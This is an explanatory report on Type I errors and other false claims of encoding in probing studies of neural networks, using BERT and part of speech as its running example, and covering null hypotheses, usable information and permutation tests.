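# Type I errors in probing studies: when the claim that a neural network encodes a feature is a false positive

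## What are probing and encoding analyses, and what counts as a false positive in them?

Probing is a set of methods for studying what information an artificial neural network holds in its internal activity. A researcher feeds text, speech or images to a trained network, records the numbers that one of its layers produces, and fits a small statistical model, the probe, that relates those numbers to a known property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. If the fit is good, researchers usually conclude that the network encodes the property. That conclusion is sometimes false, because a good fit can also come from luck, a faulty statistical test, or some property other than the one the researcher had in mind.

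The running example is whether a given layer of BERT encodes part of speech. BERT is a language model that Google trained mainly to fill in hidden words in text and released in 2018. The smaller standard version, BERT-base, has twelve layers, and each layer turns every word or piece of a word into a list of 768 numbers, called its representation at that layer. The representation depends on the rest of the sentence, so "book" has one representation in "book a table" and another in "read a book".

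### Decoding probes

A decoding probe predicts a feature from a model's internal representations. Belinkov (2022), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes it as a second classifier trained on the representations of a model whose own training is over. To probe BERT for part of speech, a researcher takes a body of text in which people have tagged each word's part of speech, commonly the English Penn Treebank. The researcher runs the text through BERT with its weights frozen and saves the 768 numbers for each word at, say, layer 6. The probe then learns to predict the tags from these numbers. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the 768 numbers for each possible tag and picks the tag with the largest sum. Training adjusts the probe's weights so that its picks match the human tags as often as possible.

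With about 45 tags, such a probe has some 35,000 adjustable weights, enough to fit chance patterns in its training words. Researchers therefore score it on held-out words, which were not used in training. Liu, Gardner and colleagues ran this experiment on every layer of BERT-base in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (2019). Their linear probe tagged 96.95% of Penn Treebank words correctly from layer 6, its best layer for the task, and 96.09% from layer 12. It reached 89.99% from layer 0, the input to the first of the twelve layers.

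A probe's accuracy means little unless we know what the probe could score without any help from the representation. Belinkov illustrates this by asking whether an arbitrary figure of 87.8 is high or low. The simplest comparison is the majority baseline, the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. If the task is to mark adverbs and 95 in 100 words are not adverbs, a probe that always answers "no" is right 95% of the time without having learned anything about adverbs. Another baseline is the same probe's score on a simpler representation. Liu and colleagues' probe scored 90.49% on GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector regardless of the sentence it appears in.

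Researchers use the score to make a claim about the network. Liu and colleagues wrote that if a simple model can predict a word's part of speech from the vector alone, one can reasonably conclude that the vector encodes the part of speech. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) calls this step an underlying assumption of the method, which seems a better description. Belinkov found that researchers took a good score as a sign of the "quality" of a representation, or of the "readability" or "extractability" of the information in it, often without defining these terms.

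### Encoding probes

An encoding probe runs the other way, from features to activations. The researcher describes each word by its features and fits a regression that uses them to predict the word's 768 activations. Part of speech is coded as a row of zeros with a single one in the column for the word's tag. If part of speech is the only feature, an ordinary regression can only predict the average noun vector for every noun and the average verb vector for every verb, so how well it fits depends on how far apart those averages are compared with how much individual words vary around them.

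The usual measure is the share of variance that the regression leaves unexplained:

unexplained variance = SS_res / SS_tot = 1 − R²

Here SS_tot is the sum of squared distances between the activations and their overall mean, and SS_res is the sum of squared distances between the activations and their predicted values. If SS_tot is 1,000 and SS_res is 900, unexplained variance is 0.9 and the features account for a tenth of the variation. A regression that ignores the features and always predicts the mean has an unexplained variance of about 1, so 1 is the counterpart of the majority baseline.

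Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, use this design with several groups of features at once. They fit ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights, first with every group and then with one group left out. The increase in unexplained variance measures what the missing group contributed beyond the others. For BERT, unexplained variance increased when they left out a syntactic group that included part of speech.

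The two directions answer different questions, as Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, explain. A decoding probe shows whether a feature is predictable from the activations, however small its place in them, while an encoding probe shows how much of the variation in the activations the feature explains. Imagine a layer in which one of the 768 numbers is +1 for nouns and −1 for verbs, while the other 767 vary just as widely for unrelated reasons. A decoding probe could separate nouns from verbs perfectly. An encoding probe would find that word class explains about 0.13% of the variance. (The word "encode" does double duty in this literature: the claim that a network encodes a feature can rest on either kind of probe.)

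### Where probing came from

By 2003, before the idea was applied to language models, neuroscientists were training classifiers on recordings of brain activity to work out what a person was looking at. Ivanova and colleagues trace the machine-learning version to several groups who took it up independently around 2016. Belinkov dates perhaps the first such studies to 2015, when two teams trained classifiers on fixed word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Other researchers soon applied the method to translation systems, sentence vectors and image classifiers. It appealed to them in large part because so little was known about what these vectors contained.

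The use of probing grew quickly. Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues searched some 28,000 papers published between 2015 and August 2023 to build *Holmes*, a benchmark of linguistic ability, and found 274 that probed language models for linguistic phenomena. About 74% of these used classifiers of the kind described above. Part of speech was the most frequently probed task, and BERT was probed in 72% of all the tasks. Only 12.5% of the studies dealt mainly with the method. The rest used probes to learn about a particular phenomenon or model, and so depended on the method being sound.

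In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformer models, the family that includes BERT. They report that the share of probing studies has fallen substantially in recent years, and suggest that awareness of probing's limits may be the reason. The number of probing studies of BERT-like models in their database dropped from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, after Belinkov's critique appeared. BERT alone still accounts for 30% of the results they collected, so this section's example is fairly representative of the published evidence.

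### Hypothesis tests and their two errors

A probe's accuracy depends partly on luck, since a different sample of words would have given a slightly different score. Hypothesis tests account for this variation. As a simpler version of the BERT question, suppose a probe has to classify 100 held-out words, half nouns and half verbs, by part of speech, and it gets 61 right.

The null hypothesis is the claim of no effect that the test tries to reject. Here, it is that the probe is guessing, with an even chance of being right on each word, independently of the others. (Probing studies use several different null hypotheses, and the choice can change the conclusion.) The test statistic is the number the researcher computes from the data to judge the hypothesis, here the count of correct answers. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a test statistic at least as extreme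 as the one observed. A guessing probe gets 61 or more out of 100 about 1.8% of the time, so the p-value is 0.018. Because the calculation assumes that the null hypothesis is true, the p-value cannot be the probability that it is true, although people often read it that way.

Before looking at the data, the researcher fixes a significance level, usually 5%, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is no higher than that. With 100 words, this means rejecting at 59 or more correct answers. A guessing probe will reach 59 about 4.4% of the time, and the researcher will then make a Type I error, which is rejecting a null hypothesis that is true. The significance level limits how often this happens, provided that the assumptions behind the calculation hold.

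The opposite mistake, a Type II error, is failing to reject a null hypothesis that is false. Suppose the layer does carry some information and the probe's true accuracy is 60%. The probe will still get fewer than 59 correct answers in about 38% of samples of 100 words. Power is the probability of avoiding this error, here about 62%, so a score below 59 is weak evidence that the layer lacks the feature. If the researcher tests 400 words, the threshold rises to 217 correct answers, the Type I rate stays just under 5%, and power rises to about 99%. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives 0.8 as the power usually expected of a reliable test. The common probing datasets in its survey range from hundreds of examples to more than 100,000, so power must vary widely between studies.

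### Three meanings of "false positive"

Papers on probing use the phrase "false positive" for three different things, and only two of them concern whether the network encodes anything.

In the narrowest use, a false positive is one item that the probe puts in the wrong class. For example, a part-of-speech probe produces a false positive for verbs when it tags "run" as a verb in "a morning run". *Variation and generality in encoding of syntactic anomaly information in sentence embeddings* (2021) uses the term in this sense. The researchers trained classifiers to detect sentences with scrambled or mismatched words, then looked at normal sentences that the classifiers had flagged by mistake. One classifier tended to flag grammatical sentences that end in a verb. Such errors help to show what a probe responds to, but they do not settle whether a claim about the network is true. The layer-6 probe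 of Liu and colleagues mislabelled about three words in a hundred, and nobody would take that as a sign that BERT does not encode part of speech.

In the second use, "false positive" refers to the result of a whole study. The researcher rejects the null hypothesis even though the representation holds nothing that would let the probe beat it, which is a Type I error in the strict sense. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) guards against this by counting a probe as successful only if its scores were significantly higher than a null distribution and at least 5% higher on average. The researchers chose this margin after seeing that probes on a part of the sentence they call "pre-critical" scored between 2.62% below the null and 1.65% above it. The margin is a sensible precaution, but it is based on the spread they happened to observe and has no stated error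 rate of its own.

In the third kind of false positive, the researcher correctly rejects the null hypothesis but draws a conclusion that does not follow. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses an example in which researchers trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. The probes did well on statements like those in the training data but failed on negated ones, even after training on other negated examples. They had probably learned a property that correlated with truth in the training sets. The researchers could correctly reject the null hypothesis of chance performance, because the activations did carry information that predicted the labels. But the probes' scores gave little support to the claim that the model represents truth.

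The same mistake can happen with part of speech. Many English words nearly always belong to one class ("the", "of", "happiness"), so a probe that can identify the word can usually name the class. Liu and colleagues obtained 90.49% from GloVe, which takes no account of the sentence, so word identity alone can produce a high score. BERT's 96.95% is well above that and the difference needs an explanation, but a test against chance would not have distinguished the two results. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) lists two more ways a high score can mislead. The activations may contain information that the model doesn't use in its predictions, which matters if the claim is about how the model works. Or the score may come from the probe itself, if it is powerful enough to work out the feature from surface patterns or memorised examples.

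The following sections cover false positives of the second and third kinds. This report uses "false claim of encoding" for both and "Type I error" only for the second.

They need different remedies. A better test fixes excess Type I errors. It uses a null distribution that matches the scores an uninformative probe would get, counts the independent observations in the data correctly, and corrects for the number of tests. The error rate then stays at the level the researcher chose, whatever the size of the dataset.

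None of this addresses the third kind, and a larger dataset can make it worse. With 100,000 independent words, half nouns and half verbs, a probe whose true accuracy is 50.5% will beat chance at the 5% level more than nine times in ten. Rejecting chance is correct here, but it is almost no evidence that the network has a usable representation of word class. The American Statistical Association's 2016 statement on p-values, summarised in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, warns that statistical significance is not the same as practical or scientific importance. A stricter significance level would not have prevented the error with the truth probes either, because their scores on familiar statements owed little to luck. The error was found by testing the probes on new sentences in which truth and its stand-in differed.

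## Which null hypothesis must be rejected before a feature is called encoded?

A significance test can provide evidence only against the null hypothesis it tests. In probing studies, that hypothesis is often that the probe performs no better than chance. Rejecting it for a probe that predicts part of speech from layer 6 of BERT doesn't show that BERT's training contributed to the result, that the layer encodes more than each word's identity, or that BERT's predictions depend on part of speech. Each of these claims needs its own null hypothesis.

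In the formulas below, R is the representation of a word at layer 6, Y is the word's part of speech, C is a confound such as the identity of the word, and O is BERT's output, the probabilities it gives for a hidden word. The mutual information I(R; Y) measures, in bits, how much knowing R or Y reduces uncertainty about the other, and it is zero only if the two are statistically independent.

1. The representation and the feature are independent: I(R; Y) = 0. Rejecting this supports the claim that the 768 numbers at layer 6 carry some information about part of speech.
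2. The feature is no easier to decode from the trained network than from a copy with random weights: D(R_trained) ≤ D(R_random), where D is the probe's expected score on new data. Rejecting this supports the claim that training made part of speech easier to decode.
3. The representation holds no information about the feature beyond the named confounds: I(R; Y | C) = 0. If C is the identity of the word, rejecting this supports the claim that layer 6 also reflects how the sentence uses the word, for instance whether "book" is a noun or a verb in it.
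4. The network's output does not depend on the feature: O(R ← r) = O(R ← r′) for all r and r′ that differ only in what they hold about Y. The arrow means that the researcher overwrites the activations and lets the network run on from there. Rejecting this supports the claim that BERT uses part of speech when it fills in a hidden word.

The claims get roughly stronger down the list, but rejecting a later hypothesis does not always mean rejecting the earlier ones. An untrained network also mixes information from neighbouring words into each vector, so a probe could predict the feature better from a layer than from the word's identity, yet do no better than it would on the same layer of an untrained network. Later sections discuss complications in testing the random-network and confound hypotheses.

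Encoding probes fit the same scheme. If a regression on part of speech predicts the activations better than their overall mean does, the average activations differ between word classes, so R and Y cannot be independent. Shen and colleagues addressed the third hypothesis when they left out one group of features and looked for a rise in unexplained variance, with the remaining groups as the confounds.

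### Why the independence hypothesis is nearly always false

People often describe probing as finding out how much information a representation holds about some property. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, take this description literally. The quantity to estimate is then

I(Y; R) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

Here H(Y) is the entropy of the tags, which is the average uncertainty about the tag of a randomly drawn word. H(Y | R) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the representation. In their English data, which use 16 tags, H(Y) is 3.61 bits. Their probe of a multilingual version of BERT left about 0.23 bits of uncertainty, so the estimated mutual information is roughly 3.38 bits.

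A probe's expected log loss is never lower than the uncertainty that remains about the feature once the representation is known. The estimate of mutual information is therefore a lower bound, and a better probe brings it closer to the true value. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex, which contradicts the usual advice to keep probes simple.

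Their main argument starts from the fact that BERT computes its representations from the sentence alone. The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, says that no computation on a piece of data can increase the information it holds about something else. If S is the sentence, then

I(Y; BERT(S)) ≤ I(Y; S)

so BERT's representations cannot hold more information about part of speech than the raw text does.

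The next step is an assumption: BERT never produces exactly the same vector for two different sentences, or for two positions in one sentence. Pimentel and colleagues consider this mild. There are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors, so an exact coincidence has essentially no chance of happening (they set aside the limited precision of computer arithmetic). If the assumption holds, BERT's computation is reversible, and someone with the vectors could in principle work out the sentence. Reversing it is also a computation, so the inequality applies again:

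I(Y; BERT(S)) ≥ I(Y; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(Y; S)

The two results together imply that BERT's representations hold exactly as much information about part of speech as the sentence does, and we know this before training any probe.

The argument also causes problems for the second and third hypotheses. It doesn't require BERT to be trained, and the uniqueness assumption is just as plausible for a copy with random weights. The trained and random networks therefore always have the same mutual information with the tags, and no experiment could correctly find a difference. For the third hypothesis, Pimentel and colleagues show that the information a representation adds to the word's identity is I(Y; S | W), the information the rest of the sentence provides about the tag of the word W. This is a property of English, so it would be the same for any reversible network.

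Independence is the least useful null hypothesis because it is false for almost any feature of the text. A sentence determines every feature that can be computed from it, such as whether its number of letters is even. A reversible representation therefore determines the feature too, so I(Y; R) equals H(Y), which is above zero unless the feature never varies. Layer 6 of BERT is therefore not independent of even letter counts, although nobody would say that BERT encodes them in any interesting sense. Part-of-speech tags come from human annotators, who sometimes disagree, but the tags are still very far from independent of the text. The null hypothesis can be true for labels with no connection to the text, such as coin flips.

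With a flexible enough probe and enough data, a test of independence will reject the null hypothesis for nearly any feature of the text. The rejection is correct, but it shows only that the dataset was large enough. Concluding from this that BERT has learned the feature would be a false claim of encoding, though not a Type I error.

Ivanova and colleagues point out that neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina". Everything the visual system gets from the eye passes through the retina, so a powerful enough decoder could identify objects from retinal signals, even though the retina does not recognise objects. Likewise, anything decodable from BERT's layer 6 is in principle decodable from layer 1.

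### Information that a probe can use

In practice, probes find differences that this argument rules out. BERT's representations should never hold less information than those of fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, because the word can be recovered from BERT's vector. Yet in six of the eleven languages that Pimentel and colleagues studied, their probes extracted less from BERT. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. In English, BERT did better, but only by 0.16 bits. The researchers attribute the negative results to limited training data, which made the necessary functions hard to learn. They accept that BERT might make grammatical information easier to extract, but they do not define "ease of extraction" rigorously and urge others to do so.

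They mention *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) as a possible exception to the lack of a definition. Xu and colleagues ask the reader to imagine intercepting an opponent's encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, since someone with unlimited computing power could work out the plans from them, but they are useless to anyone who cannot break the code. A measure of information should therefore account for who is trying to use the information.

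To do this, the researcher first chooses a set of allowed predictors, called V, such as all linear probes. Usable information, or V-information, is the improvement that the representation brings to the best predictor in the set:

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | R)

H_V(Y | R) is the lowest expected value of −log₂ f[R](Y) that any predictor f in V can achieve, where f[R](Y) is the probability f assigns to the correct label. H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest value that predictors in V can achieve without the representation. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information.

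Suppose half the words are nouns and half are verbs. Without the representation, the best prediction is 50% for each class, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. If the best linear probe always gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, the remaining uncertainty is −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits, so the usable information is about 0.85 bits.

Suppose two activations in a layer have the same sign for nouns and opposite signs for verbs, and each is equally often positive and negative. Together they determine the word class, so their mutual information with it is one bit. But no weighted sum of the two separates the classes, and the usable information for linear probes is zero. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a strongly nonlinear code can have high total information but low usable information.

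Usable information does not obey the data-processing inequality, so processing can increase it. Decrypting a message increases what a reader can get from it, and a later layer of a network can have more usable information than an earlier one. *Data Checklist*, a 2024 paper on testing datasets with this measure, explains that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. Comparisons between layers, or between a trained network and a random one, make sense again when we measure usable information.

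The definition also covers encoding probes. Xu and colleagues show that if V consists of linear regressions with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, usable information equals R² times the total variance of the predicted variable. An encoding probe predicts activations from the feature, so its R² measures the usable information the feature provides about the activations. Unlike mutual information, which is symmetric, usable information generally differs between the two directions, I_V(R → Y) and I_V(Y → R).

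Another advantage is that researchers can estimate usable information from a sample with a guaranteed margin of error, whereas mutual information between high-dimensional variables is notoriously hard to estimate. For bounded linear models, the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so four times the data halves it. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) replies differently to Pimentel and colleagues, by limiting the amount of data rather than the set of predictors. It measures how much someone with given prior beliefs could extract after seeing a finite dataset, and this quantity can also increase with processing.

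For the confound hypothesis, the usable version is

I_V(R → Y | C) = H_V(Y | C) − H_V(Y | C, R)

*Conditional probing* (2021) applies this idea, for example, to part of speech in a layer of BERT. A researcher trains one probe on a baseline, such as a fixed vector for each word, and another on the baseline combined with the BERT layer. The second probe's improvement over the first is an estimate of what the layer adds.

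Independence still implies zero usable information, so a positive value is evidence against independence. But usable information can also be zero without independence, so the hypothesis of "no usable information" could be true for a feature like whether a word has an even number of letters. For part of speech, this hypothesis is very easy to reject using GloVe vectors or any layer that preserves word identity in a form the probe can read. When researchers write that BERT encodes part of speech, they usually mean that it learned something in training beyond a list of words and their tags. That claim requires rejecting the random-network and confound hypotheses, both stated in terms of usable information.

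The weak point of this approach is the choice of V. Many researchers choose linear probes, reasoning that the next stage of the network could read out the same information. Ivanova and colleagues object that most transformations between the layers of language models are nonlinear, so a linear probe may miss information that the network can use. *Representation in large language models* defends simple probes with an analogy to a scavenger hunt. If a child can follow the clues, an adult can too, but if the child fails, the adult may still succeed. By this reasoning, a linear probe's success is good evidence that the rest of the network could use the information, but its failure is poor evidence that the network could not. This seems right, but even a successful linear probe doesn't show that the network actually uses the information.

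### Decoding features that the task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether probes can decode a feature that did not help the network with its task. The task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They trained models on MultiNLI, which contains 392,702 sentence pairs.

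For each of three grammatical features, they built a control dataset by keeping only the pairs in which both sentences had the same fixed value for that feature. In the tense dataset, for example, every sentence's main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help a model distinguish the three answers. For comparison, they trained the same models on random MultiNLI samples of the same size, in which the feature varied.

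The four models were small by current standards. One added up a sentence's word vectors, and the other three were versions of a recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word. All four started from GloVe vectors. After training, Ravichander and colleagues froze each model and trained a probe with one hidden layer of 200 units on its sentence vectors. They used different words to carry the feature in the probe's training and test sentences, so the probe could not succeed by memorising particular verbs or nouns. Guessing would have given 50% accuracy.

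| Feature | Fixed value in the control dataset | Training pairs | Probe accuracy when the feature varied | Probe accuracy when the feature was fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | Past | 69,652 | 80.4–82.9% | 78.4–82.8% |
| Subject number | Singular | 102,452 | 76.6–81.5% | 75.7–79.5% |
| Object number | Singular | 43,178 | 72.7–76.1% | 72.4–75.5% |

The ranges cover the four models. Fixing the feature made little difference to the probes. On test pairs with the same fixed value, models trained on control data did about as well at their task as the others, and usually slightly better.

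Much of the decodable information came from the GloVe vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues trained on the full dataset and replaced GloVe with random starting vectors, probe accuracy for tense in one recurrent model fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. When they repeated the control experiment with random starting vectors, probes still decoded tense with 61% to 64% accuracy and subject number with 67% to 71%, again whether or not the feature had varied in training.

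The control datasets have two weaknesses. The researchers sorted the sentences automatically, with rules that matched an existing set of labels for these features only 88% to 89% of the time, so some sentences with the other value probably remained. Also, a model trained without the present tense has no opportunity to learn to discard tense, so it may pass on the difference later for that reason alone.

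A second experiment with artificial data avoids both problems. The researchers trained a model to classify whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. Strings with and without c appeared throughout training, and c was irrelevant to the answer. Probes still detected it well above chance. They did worse when the model's representation was smaller, although the model's accuracy on the task hardly changed, which suggests that networks with spare capacity retain information the task doesn't require.

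In these experiments the independence hypothesis is false, and the fourth hypothesis, that the output does not depend on the feature, is true or close to true. We cannot use a probe's accuracy to distinguish this case from one where the network relies on the feature. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use probes to identify the information behind a model's decisions. Their results show that 96.95% accuracy at layer 6 would not be enough to determine whether BERT uses part of speech. The results do not show that BERT ignores it, because they left transformers such as BERT to future work.

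### Is decodability enough for representation?

Some philosophers and scientists would say these networks still represented tense. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the positions into three levels. On the first, a representation is any internal state that carries information about something. The second adds that the information must be relevant to the system's goals or in a format the system could use, and the third requires that the system actually uses it. Most decoding studies with linear probes operate at the second level.

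The case for decodability draws on the old philosophical idea that one thing can carry information about another, as smoke does about fire and a thermometer does about temperature. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) observes that if mental representation means carrying information, probing results are directly relevant to it, and nothing in particular prevents language models from representing the world. *Readout Representation* (2025) goes further and defines the representation of a signal as the set of all activation patterns from which the signal can be recovered, whatever caused them.

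I find the practical argument for this side the most persuasive.

Baker and colleagues note that engineers often adapt a trained network to a new task, where it matters only whether the information is present in a usable form, not whether the original network used it. Ravichander and colleagues also accept using probes for this purpose. Strictly requiring a feature to affect behaviour would exclude some plausible cases of encoding too. For example, working memory can hold something that turns out not to be needed, and it seems odd to say that the brain did not represent it.

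The main objection is that carrying information about a feature is too weak a condition for representing it. A person's heart rate carries information about how excited they are, but few people would say that it represents excitement. *Representation in large language models* gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink available at the factory where it was printed. The map represents the streets because someone can navigate by it, but nobody uses it to find out about the ink. The paper therefore proposes two further conditions, that the system must be able to use the information and that the state must help cause behaviour that reliably relates to the feature.

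A further objection to equating representation with carrying information is that this leaves no room for error. Suppose that layer 6 of BERT gives "love" in "love is blind" a vector typical of verbs, and BERT then makes predictions that would suit a verb. We would naturally say that the layer misrepresents the word. But if representing is only carrying information, the layer has made no mistake, because vectors of this type carry the true information that a word is either a verb or a noun like this one. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, therefore requires that a representation carry information, that the system use this information for its task, and that misrepresentation be possible. *Representation in large language models* rejects the last requirement as a test, because a system can also fail by misusing a good representation, as a driver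 can get lost by holding an accurate map upside down.

Those who require that the network use the feature also face a difficulty, because a state's causal role does not reveal what it represents. Baker and colleagues give the example of frogs. Scientists identified the neural activity behind prey-catching decades ago and still disagree about what it represents. The word "feature" can obscure this gap. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that researchers use it both for a component of the network, such as a direction in its activations, and for a property of the input. Finding a direction that separates nouns from verbs does not establish that the direction represents word class for the network.

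*Representation biases* (2025) describes a compromise that many neuroscientists accept, in which a pattern of activity counts as a representation if researchers can reliably decode the expected content from it and changing it alters behaviour in the expected way. To test the second condition in BERT, researchers could edit the layer-6 vector of "book" from noun to verb and check whether the model then favours neighbouring words that suit a verb. A general loss of accuracy would be weaker evidence, since the edit might have damaged other information in the same activations. Even a clear effect would not show where the network processes part of speech, because, as Ivanova and colleagues note, removing that information from an early layer will impair a network that does not process it until several layers later.

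## How is a probe's score tested against chance?

Comparing a probe's score with chance tests only the weakest of the four null hypotheses, that the representation and the feature are independent. Researchers can still get this test wrong, and the most basic mistake is to score the probe on the words it was trained on.

### Why training accuracy proves nothing

Suppose a researcher takes one word from each of 300 sentences, records the word's 768 activations at layer 6 of BERT, and labels it "noun" or "verb" by flipping a coin. A linear probe can almost certainly learn all 300 labels without error. One way is to find 768 weights that give +1 for every word labelled "noun" and −1 for every word labelled "verb". This means solving 300 equations with 768 unknowns, and a solution exists for any labels as long as the 300 activation vectors are linearly independent.

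Thomas Cover worked out the general case in 1965. Take N points in d dimensions with no accidental alignments, such as three points on one line. The number of two-class labellings that a linear probe with an intercept can fit perfectly is

C(N, d) = 2 × Σ (N − 1 choose k), summed over k = 0, 1, ..., d

There are 2^N possible labellings of N words, and C(N, d), the number the probe can fit using d activations, equals 2^N whenever N is at most d + 1. With 768 activations, the probe can therefore fit any labelling of up to 769 words. It can fit practically all labellings of 1,200 words, exactly half of those of 1,538 words, and almost none of those of 2,000. Perfect training accuracy on 300 words is no evidence about BERT, because the researcher could have predicted it without knowing the labels.

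Encoding probes have a milder form of the same problem. If 300 words have 45 different tags in random order, an ordinary regression on the tags, scored on the same words used to fit it, will explain an average of 44/299 of the variance, or about 15%.

### Counting correct answers on held-out words

The earlier example of a probe that got 61 of 100 held-out words right used a binomial test. In general, if a guessing probe is right on each of n words with probability p₀, the p-value for k correct answers is:

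p = Σ (n choose i) × p₀^i × (1 − p₀)^(n − i), summed over i = k, ..., n

For two equally common classes, p₀ is 0.5. The thresholds for a one-sided test at the 5% level are:

| Held-out words | Correct answers needed | Accuracy needed | Actual Type I error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 26 | 65.0% | 4.0% |
| 100 | 59 | 59.0% | 4.4% |
| 1,000 | 527 | 52.7% | 4.7% |

The actual rates fall below 5% because the number of correct answers has to be whole.

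*Exceeding chance level by chance* (Combrisson and Jerbi, 2015) includes a table of such thresholds for brain-signal studies, where small samples are common. The threshold is 62.5% for 40 items and 58% for 100. A classifier has to exceed these scores, although the table's caption calls them minimal rates. A probe that gets exactly 25 of 40 right (62.5%) has a p-value of 0.077. The paper also reports that classifiers trained on Gaussian noise could reach 70% accuracy with small samples, so a fixed rule such as "well above 50%" gives little protection against false positives.

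A binomial test against 50% is misleading when the classes are unequal. If 70 of 100 held-out words are nouns, a probe that only matches the majority baseline gets a p-value of about 0.00004. The usual fix is to set p₀ to the majority baseline, which raises the threshold to 78 correct answers. A probe that ignores the representation cannot beat that baseline on average, so the Type I error rate stays under control. However, the test loses power, because a probe can extract real information about the smaller class and still score below 78.

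Hackett, Thudumu and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Objective Matters in Extreme Low-Data FGVC*, give an extreme example. They probed image networks with 37 photographs of emeralds, which a gemologist had sorted into three clarity grades of 21, 9 and 7 stones. As a control, they trained a linear probe on random numbers in place of the networks' 768 activations. It graded 21 of the 37 stones correctly, the same score as always guessing the largest grade. A binomial test against a chance level of one in three would have given this result a p-value of about 0.003, even though the probe's inputs were noise.

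With the best of the real networks, the same kind of probe got 22 right, one more than with the random numbers. Accuracy was a poor measure here. The researchers ranked the networks by AUC, which is the probability that the probe scores a random member of a class higher than a random non-member. Its chance level is 0.5 whatever the class sizes. Averaged over the three grades, AUC was 0.768 for the real network and 0.474 for the random numbers.

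### The permutation test

The binomial formula works only for counts of right and wrong answers. For AUC, R² or any other score, a researcher can use a permutation test, which builds the null distribution from the data. For part of speech in layer 6, it goes as follows:

1. Train the probe, score it on held-out words, and call the result T_obs.
2. Shuffle the tags among the words and leave the representations as they are.
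3. Train a new probe from scratch on the shuffled tags, repeating every choice that depended on the tags, such as the strength of regularisation.
4. Score the new probe against the shuffled tags of the held-out words.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 B times and compute the p-value:

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores ≥ T_obs) / (B + 1)

If 4 of 999 shuffled scores are at least as high as T_obs, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. For an encoding probe, the researcher shuffles the features among the words in the same way, refits the regression, and compares R² on held-out words.

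This test is still valid when the classes are unequal in size. *Beyond Perfect Scores* (Wadduwage, Jayakody and Zimianitis, 2026) explains that the shuffled data have the same imbalance as the real data. If a probe can get 70% by always answering "noun", the shuffled scores will cluster near 70% too. The test also accounts for the probe's flexibility, since every shuffle uses the same kind of probe.

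Refitting the probe takes a lot of compute, but a researcher with a single independent set of held-out words can avoid it. The trained probe's predictions for these words are fixed, so the researcher only needs to shuffle the held-out tags and recount how many predictions match.

A single run on random data can't replace the full set of shuffles, because it doesn't show how widely scores on noise vary. When Hackett and colleagues trained XGBoost, a probe made of many decision trees, on random numbers, its AUC was 0.689. The same probe scored 0.706 and 0.713 on two real networks, with permutation p-values of 0.021 and 0.023. The score on random numbers was probably close to significant too, which will occasionally happen by chance. The researchers took the result as a reason for caution with nonlinear probes, but it is a better reason for caution with single baselines.

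### Why the formula adds 1

The 1 in the numerator counts the real labelling. If the null hypothesis is true, the real tags are one more random arrangement, so T_obs is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 scores. With 99 shuffles and no ties, T_obs has a 5% chance of being among the top five of the 100 scores, and the formula gives a p-value of 0.05 or less exactly when it is.

Many researchers leave the 1 out and report the plain share of shuffled scores that reach T_obs. This seems natural, because the share is an unbiased estimate of the p-value that an unlimited number of shuffles would give. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that it nevertheless produces too many Type I errors. Under the null hypothesis, the number of shuffled scores that reach T_obs is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or any other number up to B. The chance that the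 plain share is no higher than the significance level α is therefore

(⌊Bα⌋ + 1) / (B + 1)

where ⌊Bα⌋ is Bα rounded down. At the 5% level, the true error rate is 9.5% with 20 shuffles, 5.9% with 100 and 5.1% with 1,000. The excess is small for a single test with many shuffles. Hackett and colleagues left out the 1, and including it would change their lowest p-value only from 0.003 to 0.004. But the error rate can never fall below 1/(B + 1), however strict the significance level. With 1,000 shuffles and a level of 0.0001, it is ten times too high.

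Phipson and Smyth were most concerned about p-values of exactly zero. They describe a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles for each. Even if no gene had any effect, about 30 would get a p-value of zero if it were calculated as the share of shuffles that scored at least as high as the real data. No correction for the number of tests could remove them. A researcher who tests every activation in every layer of BERT would have the same problem.

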